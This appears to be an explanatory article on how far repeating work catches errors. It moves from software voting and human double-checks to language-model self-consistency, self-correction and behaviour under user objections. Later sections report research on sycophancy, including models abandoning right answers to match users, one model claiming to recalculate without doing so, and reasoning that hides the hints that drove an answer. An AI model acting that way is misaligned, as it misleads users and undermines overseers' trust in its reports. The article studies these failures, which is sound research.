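Voting would still have helped considerably. An average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times, compared with about once if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, far less than the improvement of more than 600 times expected under independence.

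Some of the shared mistakes came from natural but incorrect shortcuts. For example, several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons with limited precision, so two different angles could have cosines that counted as equal.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the problem was small and that the experiment hadn't followed a strict enough development process. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, in which separate teams follow rules that limit communication between them and must do some things differently. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that some critics had misdescribed their experiment.

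Stricter rules might have reduced the number of shared failures, but keeping programmers apart can't make their failures independent if they all find the same cases difficult. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown this mathematically in 1985. Suppose one case in a hundred is so hard that half of all programmers get it wrong, and nobody fails on the others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of cases. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of cases. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.25% of all cases and a hundred times the rate expected under independence.

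Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the argument to versions written by different methods. If cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for another, two versions, one written by each method, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This supports Avizienis's demand for deliberate differences between teams, as long as the differences affect which cases are hard. Using different programming languages wouldn't help much if every team misunderstood the same sentence in the specification.

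### What makes a second attempt more independent?

The evidence is strongest for asking another person, at least for estimates. In both the casino contests and the Basel experiment, another person's guess was worth more than one's own second guess. For more detailed work, the benefit is limited. In a randomized trial that Tang, Wang and colleagues published in January 2025, 100 people copied figures on side effects from reports of medical studies and then cross-checked their work. Cross-checking reduced the number of errors, but many remained.

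It also seems to help if the checker can't see the first answer. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019) reports an experiment in which 412 students looked for errors that the researchers had deliberately made when typing up 20 data sheets. Students who retyped the data so the two versions could be compared found more errors than students who looked over the entries or read them aloud with a partner. This favors redoing Ines's sum on a fresh sheet over rereading the old one. But retyping also forces people to attend to each entry, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from not relying on the earlier version. Few studies have tested whether hiding the first nurse's answer helps in hospitals.

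Waiting probably works for a similar reason, since people forget their earlier answer and how they reached it. Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin found in 2010 that people who could hold less in working memory gained more from averaging two of their own guesses. The casino data support a benefit from delay, though the two experiments with a three-week gap give less consistent results. Waiting can't help with errors that don't depend on memory, such as those caused by the smudge on Ines's receipt.

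The theoretical case for changing the method is strong, but there is little evidence from people. Apart from the disputed result from Basel, that evidence includes an experiment, described by Patient Safety Solutions, in which nurses used checklists while giving simulated chemotherapy. The nurses caught more errors of some kinds when the checklist named the exact details to compare on the label and the order. A general reminder to "think critically" made almost no difference, and neither checklist was clearly better for finding wrongly programmed pumps. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices suggests that scanning a barcode may be more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but a second nurse may be better at noticing an incorrectly set pump.

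## How often does a language model repeat its own mistakes?

People who answer a question twice tend to remember their first answer. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no access to an earlier attempt unless someone includes it in the *context*, the text the model works from when it answers. Researchers can therefore ask one model the same question dozens of times, with a fresh context each time, and count how often it makes the same mistake.

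### What changes between attempts, and what stays the same

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model is adding up Ines's receipts and should now carry a 3. If "3" has a probability of 97% and "2" has a probability of 3%, about three attempts in a hundred will carry the wrong digit and end with 82.60. This is a slip, because a new attempt would very likely pick the right digit.

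The random choices differ between attempts, but every attempt uses the same prompt and the same *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. If the prompt and weights make a wrong date or a wrong reading of the question the most probable continuation, most attempts will contain the same error. This is a systematic error, like Ines's misreading of the smudged receipt.

Many errors recur on some attempts but not others. A model might get one question wrong on 5% of attempts, another on 60% and a third every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of variation, in which Claude Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

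Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such preferences explain why a model's wrong answers so often agree. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option science questions at graduate level, and AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each question, they estimated how often a model gives each answer, then simulated independent random draws at those rates. For five models whose weights anyone can download, the simulated attempts agreed on wrong answers about as often as the real ones did, so the models' preferences on each question can explain the agreement.

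For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, so the loading may have differed between people's attempts. Such differences would be more than enough to explain the gap.

The randomness seems to matter mainly while the model is writing its reasoning, which has apparently settled the answer by the time the model gives it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer each GPQA Diamond question 64 times and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D when it answered. Even when an attempt ended in a different answer from the model's most common one, the letter it gave was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as any other.

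### When does voting help?

If most of a model's errors are slips, it makes sense to collect many attempts and take the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called *self-consistency*, in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which voting over 40 attempts raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The right answer can win the vote without a majority, for example when it comes up on 30% of attempts and the rest are scattered over many wrong answers.

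Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on 45%. A vote over thousands of attempts will almost always be wrong, so it does worse than a single attempt.

Bahuguna found that this was the usual situation for two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 attempts made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because large gains on a few questions outweighed losses on most of the others. The result is less surprising for Llama-3-8B, which got only 27.3% right on a single attempt, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing, than for Qwen2.5-7B, which was clearly better than chance.

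Voting helps stronger models less. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on 150 mathematics competition questions. A vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the attempts in only 43% of cases, so in the other 57% no method of choosing among them could have found it.

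### Estimating the recurrence share

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides enough data to estimate the recurrence share for one model, Qwen3-8B. The model's long reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Althoubi ran the model eight times in each mode on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

The table's estimate of how often a model repeats a wrong answer is the share of errors that survive voting, multiplied by the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If voting removes slips and leaves systematic errors, the surviving share is the error rate after voting divided by the error rate of a single attempt. That share alone would be an overestimate. The earlier formulas assumed that a systematic error always produces the same wrong total, but a language model can fail on a question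 every time and give a different wrong answer each time, in which case a second attempt would reveal that something was wrong.

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that are wrong | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Eight-attempt votes that are wrong | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of errors that survive voting | 84% | 68% |
| Chance that two wrong answers match | 51% | 38% |
| Estimated recurrence share (q) | 43% | 26% |
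| Approximate Bayes factor of a match (1/q) | 2.3 | 3.9 |

A matching second answer would raise the probability that the first is right from 95.7% to about 98% with reasoning on, and from 84% to about 95% with reasoning off.

These estimates are rough. With reasoning on, the vote was wrong on only 18 problems. Using only the first of the eight attempts as the baseline would lower the surviving share from 84% to 69%, and the recurrence share to about 35%. The chance that two wrong answers match is also averaged over problems, so a problem with two errors counts as much as one with eight.

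There is better evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off, and wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The difference remained in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi looked only at questions that both modes had got wrong at least twice. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because the questions still answered wrongly with reasoning on are harder ones, where a particular mistake is tempting.

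Reasoning therefore made errors rarer, but the remaining ones were harder to catch by repeating the work, as they are with careful people. Across the eight models that Althoubi tested, voting still removed an average of about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both with and without reasoning.

Rewording a question is a more demanding test than repeating it, because it changes the prompt as well as the random choices. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on finance questions, using variants that included paraphrases, translations and irrelevant additions. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models got about nine questions in ten right. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where their answers scored at least 0.8 for consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 77.7% of those errors were identical in every version. So nearly half of all the errors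 stayed the same however the question was changed. Unless the answer key was wrong, these errors probably came from the weights and not from an unlucky choice of words.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still see whether a model's attempts agree. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to detect false answers with a measure called *semantic entropy*. The method collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

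−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, it's 1, and if all ten are different, it's about 3.3. High entropy suggests that the model is making its answer up. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this catches only some false answers.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, misses errors that don't vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. They measured how often semantic entropy rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one, where a coin toss would score 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 88%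 when the errors varied and 46% when they were self-consistent. The score can fall below 50% because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, which counts as most reliable, while some correct answers vary a little.

Across nine models from two families, errors that varied between attempts became much less common as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. All nine models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 make far fewer errors of both kinds. But as varied errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors will be self-consistent, and checking whether a model's answers agree can't detect those.

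Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 often repeated its mistakes in the data that Zhang and colleagues also used. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had each asked models a selection of hard questions, 50 times per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried the question got a consistent wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts.

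Some of these attempts agreed partly because of where an option stood in the list. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. Ordinary repetition leaves the order fixed, so shuffling the options is an easy way to add variation between attempts. Ding also warns that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

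Agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that agents generally did better on tasks where they behaved consistently. But on hard tasks, automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent results as wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were real errors. Consistency in this study was partly a sign that a task was easy, so it was least informative on hard tasks.

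Researchers have looked for other signals in a model's output that could help decide which attempts to trust. Bahuguna tried averaging the model's uncertainty over every token in a response. This mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because the final answer was one token in about 600. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more confident attempts more weight in a vote, with eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time.

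Agreement among attempts can still save effort. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping as soon as the attempts agreed used 60% fewer attempts than always making 50, with the same error rate. There is no point in making further attempts if they would only repeat the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Looking again at an answer already in the context

When a model checks its answer in the same conversation, the first answer is in the context, so it affects the probability of every token the model writes next. The check therefore depends not only on the same weights and prompt as the first answer, but also on the earlier reasoning, including any mistakes in it.

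Jie Huang and colleagues concluded in "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023) that models of the time struggled with *self-correction*, which means correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes became less accurate when they tried. A model may fail to correct an error because it can't solve the problem, or because the presence of its earlier answer prevents it from producing a solution it could otherwise reach.

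Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting the same error in two places. The wrong answer appeared either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user's message claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when the same claim was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

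Tsui calls the difference a *blind spot* and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Fourteen open models without built-in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. If a model with that average blind spot recovered from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages, it would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

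Adding "Wait" after a mistake often led the models to correct it, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples. Those for ordinary chatbots rarely show someone changing course halfway through an answer, while those written by reasoning models contain many words such as "wait" and "however". Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

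This is good evidence that an earlier answer can stop a model from correcting a mistake it is able to correct. It is weaker evidence about the mistakes models make on their own. A planted error in an easy sum is like a slip, since the model would seldom have made it unprompted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Making an error look like someone else's removes the blind spot, but the model checking the error still has the same weights that produced it.

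Ma and Zhang tried this kind of second look with a newer reasoning model. They had it answer GPQA Diamond questions at least 16 times each and kept the cases in which its attempts disagreed substantially. They then showed it the competing answers and had it solve the question again several times, changing the original majority answer only if all the new solutions agreed on a different one. This happened in 13 of 353 cases, too few to fix many errors, but all 13 changes were corrections. Some cases involved the same question, so the effective sample is smaller than 353.

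### Rechecking within a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. After reaching an answer, they may write "let me verify this" and go through the problem again before replying. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this rechecking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning on mathematics problems from each of eight models, and used another model to mark every point where a chain reached a possible answer.

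In more than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next, the model either kept the same wrong answer or stayed correct. Usually, fewer than 2% of the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of what the models wrote, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A check of a correct answer should confirm it, so the 90% figure is not as bad as it sounds. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and its final answer 82.5% of the time, rechecking has removed one error in eight, which may be worth the extra text when errors have serious consequences. Kang and colleagues found that stopping the models early cut the reasoning text by 24.5% but reduced accuracy by up to 2.9%.

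The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a first answer was more likely to be wrong. Training on examples with plenty of rechecking made models more accurate, but almost entirely by improving their first answers. Compared with training on examples that stopped at the first answer, it raised first-answer accuracy by 3.75 points on average, and later rechecking added another 0.3 points.

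A model can be made to repeat only part of its reasoning. Bahuguna describes a 2026 experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut off reasoning models' chains partway and had the models write new endings. Correct chains led back to the same answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Within a single question, this test ranked a correct chain above a wrong one 54% to 80% of the time, depending on the combination.

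### Is another model a better check?

A different model has different weights, so it might avoid the first model's systematic errors. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models can make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across more than 350 models, it found a rate of 60%. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

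*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also includes agreement on correct answers and the probabilities each model gives to the options. Both measures adjust for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because they are right. But they count all wrong answers the same, and accurate models may share an error because it is close to the truth.

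Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which leaves out every question that either model gets right. Those questions matter most for checking an answer, because a second model that gets them right will expose the first one's error. Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on the second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answers. Adding this to a detector based on the first model alone improved the detection of self-consistent errors, especially when the second model was larger and from a different family.

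However, models trained by different companies can still make the same errors. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models was compared. Their general preferences for certain letters would have produced 27% to 38% agreement. Each comparison involved at most 15 questions.

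Ma and Zhang's experiment lets us compare several checks directly. After each vote over 16 attempts, they collected eight more answers from the same model, a different model, or running programs that the first model wrote. The table shows how often at least six of the eight agreed with the original vote. The Bayes factors and the percentages for correct votes follow from the overall rates that Ma and Zhang report.

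| Source of the eight new answers | Agreed when the vote was right | Agreed when the vote was wrong | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 81% | 25% | 3.3 |
| A less accurate model | 70% | 20% | 3.4 |
| A more accurate model | 86% | 13% | 6.8 |
| Programs by the same model | 60% | 6.5% | 9.2 |

On these questions, agreement from a less accurate model confirmed an answer about as well as agreement from the same model. Agreement from a more accurate model confirmed it better, but it was simpler to use that model from the start. Combining an 8-billion-parameter model's vote with help from either of two stronger models was less accurate than using the stronger model's eight answers alone.

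Programs gave the strongest confirmation, though the figure of 6.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 14%. They also failed to produce six usable answers in about a quarter of cases. Ma and Zhang ran a small test of whether running the programs mattered, using ones written by the model gpt-oss-20b. Running them changed 15 answers on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model instead predicted what the same programs would print, no answers changed. Running a program on a computer avoids the model's arithmetic slips, but it doesn't correct a program based on a misread question.

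## What does a model learn by working a problem again after a user objects?

Suppose Ines's friend photographs the four receipts and asks a chatbot to add them up. It answers 92.60. He got 86.60 himself, so he replies that the total doesn't look right. The chatbot adds the figures again, gets the same total and stands by it.

The user's objection to the first answer and the second calculation that matched it are both evidence about the total, each with its own Bayes factor. The chatbot's weights don't change during the conversation, so it can learn only how confident it should now be. The objection can also influence the result of the second calculation, which would make the match weaker evidence than it seems.

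### What is the objection worth?

An objection is evidence of a mistake only if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer gives the model no evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that when an assistant had disagreed with real users, they pushed back 19.3% of the time if it was right and 23.8% if it was wrong, with a language model judging which answers were right. An objection was therefore only 1.2 times as likely after a mistake, and should lower an assistant's confidence from 90% to 88%. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of these cases, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would lower confidence from 90% to 82%. On either estimate, an ordinary objection is weak evidence. A language model playing the user objected to 21% of right answers and 49% of wrong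 ones, so experiments with simulated users can make objections look more informative than real users' objections are.

The weight should also depend on who objects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to questions that four frontier models would otherwise have answered correctly. The models adopted a false claim more often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own opinion, and least often when it was attributed to an unspecified third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record.

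Shapira and colleagues conclude that models defer too much to users, a tendency called *sycophancy*, because they treat a user's claim as information and give it too much weight. Researchers often explain sycophancy as a bid for approval, but the models in this experiment deferred about as much when the prompt said that only a private grader would see their answers. This overweighting makes sycophancy harder to fix. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed reliable sources much less often, 27% of the time compared with 98%. In half of these cases, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right.

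An objection that gives a reason can be more useful than a bare one, because the model can check the reason. However, bad reasons persuade models too. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o adopted another model's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78% when the answer came with irrelevant reasoning, and 87% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. The experiment used questions on which GPT-4o was already easy to sway, so the increase matters more than the rates. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, similarly found that objections with citations did the most to turn right answers into wrong ones.

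### What does a matching re-run add?

Ines's friend has done the sum himself and can name a different total, so his objection is stronger evidence than the average one. If he and the chatbot are equally accurate, then each is about as likely to be right as the other, as with the two diners. Ignoring the small chance that both are wrong, 92.60 has an even chance of being correct before the chatbot adds the figures again.

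The kind of mistakes the chatbot makes determines how much a matching total should raise those odds. The table applies the earlier formulas to two chatbots, again assuming that a slip can lead to any of ten wrong totals (m = 10).

| | Mostly slips | Mostly systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip on each attempt (e) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a systematic error (s) | 2% | 8% |
| First answers that are wrong: 1 − (1 − s)(1 − e) | 11.8% | 11.7% |
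| Recurrence share (q): s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + e] | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Chance of repeating a right answer: 1 − e | 90% | 96% |
| Chance of repeating a wrong answer: q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e/m | 14.6% | 63.3% |
| Bayes factor of a match | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Confidence in 92.60, starting from 50% | 86% | 60% |

Each chatbot was 88% likely to be right before the friend objected, so he couldn't tell from their accuracy scores which kind he was using. For the chatbot whose errors are mostly slips, getting the same total again restores nearly all of the confidence that his objection removed. For the other, it restores only about a quarter, because a chatbot that has misread the smudged receipt will usually misread it again.

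The calculation assumes that the friend is equally likely to disagree after either kind of error. If he has the paper receipts and the chatbot has only a blurred photograph, a misreading is the more likely explanation, and the match is weaker evidence. If he is working from the same photograph and would probably misread the same digit, his disagreement suggests a slip, and the match is stronger evidence.

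### How can the challenge spoil the test?

These figures also assume that the chatbot adds up the receipts again without seeing its first answer or the friend's objection, but both are in its context. The first answer makes it more likely to get 92.60 again, and the objection makes it less likely, whether or not that is the correct total.

Suppose the chatbot simply repeats its first answer on a fraction *c* of occasions, yields and gives a different answer on a fraction *y*, and really adds the figures again on the rest. If it mostly makes slips, as in the first column above, the probability that it gives 92.60 again is

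- c + (1 − c − y) × 0.90 if 92.60 is right
- c + (1 − c − y) × 0.146 if 92.60 is wrong

Starting from even odds, the friend's confidence in 92.60 should then be as follows:

| What the chatbot does | After it repeats 92.60 | After it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the figures again | 86% | 10% |
| Repeats its answer half the time, otherwise adds again | 62% | 10% |
| Yields half the time, otherwise adds again | 86% | 37% |
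| Repeats 40% of the time, yields 40%, adds again 20% | 57% | 42% |
| Repeats half the time, yields half the time | 50% | 50% |

If a chatbot is stubborn, a repeated answer is less informative, but a switch is just as informative as it would be otherwise, because stubbornness alone wouldn't make it switch. When a chatbot tends to defer to users, a switch is weak evidence, but it must have worked the problem again if it repeats its answer.

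In the last row the chatbot never does the sum. It switches half the time whether it was right or wrong, so both Bayes factors are 0.5/0.5 = 1, and neither switching nor holding is evidence about whether its first answer was right. The same is true of any other switching rate that is equal for right and wrong answers. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers under challenge and 95% of its wrong ones, the fact that it kept an answer is no reason to believe it.

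In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's first answer and outside advice each affect its second answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then asked again, showing the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

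Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With contrary advice, the rates rose to 85% when the answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high. Its own answer was the only new information it had received. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model.

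But Gemma also gave too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice raised it only slightly too much. Even advice that was supposedly 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, made Gemma switch more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%. The advice didn't come from a user, and the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested are now old. Still, the experiment shows that one model can give too much weight both to its own answer and to disagreement. The two biases may partly cancel in how often the model switches, but that doesn't make its second answer a better test of the first.

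### What happens when users challenge a model?

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tasks, and each answer was then met with one of five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

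All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a switch was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it was about three times as likely to switch when it had been wrong. Llama 2 13B changed 63.5% of its wrong answers and 58.8% of its right ones, so its switches were almost no evidence. GPT-4 still became less accurate because 88% of its first answers were right, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones.

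Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this into a rule. Let *k* be the share of right answers that a model abandons under challenge and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited to a 96-token reply, the small model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. At the longer limit, the break-even accuracy, below which a challenge helps, was 76%. The model had started at 66%, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

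Lee interprets this as self-correction that short replies had hidden. However, the model gave its first answer as a single letter with no working, so its long reply to the challenge was its first chance to reason. Much of the gain may come from working through the problem for the first time rather than rechecking it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that got the same extra space but no objection.

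Models corrected themselves much less in other tests. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on chemistry problems abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It was given its previous answer but not its earlier reasoning. One explanation is that "wrong" doesn't identify the right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that challenging an answer without suggesting another makes answers unstable but doesn't move them in any particular direction, while naming an answer, right or wrong, moves models toward it.

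*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore had users suggest a specific answer, which was wrong when the model had been right and correct when the model had been wrong. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reanalyzed the results for seven models and tested three more.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
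| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

If GPT-4o agrees with a user's correction, that is some evidence the correction is right, since it accepted right suggestions nearly ten times as often as wrong ones. SmolLM3-3B agreed with every suggestion, so its agreement is worthless as evidence. Gemma3-4B accepted suggestions more often when the user was wrong, so its agreement should make a user slightly less confident. The last three rows don't all use the same method, because Nee and colleagues made Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B answer with a single letter, which gave them no room for working.

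Reasoning models are usually steadier. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine of them eight times in a row on each question the model had answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned the right answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. Because Li and colleagues started only from right answers, they can't distinguish a model that checks its work from one that never changes its mind.

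In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied both directions in newer models. They also asked each question again in the same conversation with the objection deleted, to separate the effect of the objection from the effect of being asked twice. In one task, six models followed two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and said whether one of them ended above a threshold. Most of the models had long reasoning switched off.

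Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to most objections by doing the calculation. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Mild doubt increased the rate at which it gave up wrong answers by 65 percentage points more than the rate for right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without any visible calculation. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by about 16 points. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish the two models' behavior.

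### Can a model write its reasoning to fit the answer?

In one of Huang and Zhang's examples, Haiku 4.5 correctly worked through 54 rounds of arithmetic. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a wrong value that matched the user's opinion.

A more elaborate reply would not necessarily have been better evidence. Suppose the chatbot has in effect settled on 86.60 because the friend suggested it, and then writes out an addition that comes to 86.60. The addition would have reached that total whatever amounts were on the receipts, so it has a Bayes factor of 1, however many steps it contains. The same is true of an addition written to defend 92.60. Both are like Wittgenstein's imagined experiment, in which the person imagining the experiment also supplies its result.

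A reader can't always tell when this has happened. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared models' direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning, after a user had suggested a wrong option. Reasoning usually helped. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered directly, it adopted the user's suggestion on 38% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. Reasoning first lowered that rate to 8%, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 8% to 17%. Some of the reasoning that ended in the user's answer contained miscalculations or invented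 facts that supported it. This reasoning was about as long and complex as ordinary reasoning, so it was hard to identify by its style.

Feng and colleagues also used the internal activity of three open models to estimate which answer each was leaning toward as it wrote. That answer could change along the way, which suggests that written reasoning sometimes affects the answer and doesn't merely justify it. So a derivation written after an objection may actually work through the problem again or may only rationalize an answer, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

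An earlier derivation in the context can also make a model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with a full round-by-round calculation containing one planted mistake. Under two kinds of challenge, the model gave up the wrong answer less often than when the context contained only the wrong value. It still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of its replies, and abandoned a correct one in 6% and 4%. It was therefore nearly ten times as likely to switch when the calculation was wrong, though the experiment tested only a single slip.

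The friend should also be careful about what he infers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot his hypothesis. The chatbot then selects evidence to show him on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. If he treats this evidence as independent, he becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Likewise, if the chatbot switches to 86.60 because the friend said 86.60, its agreement gives him no new evidence for that answer.

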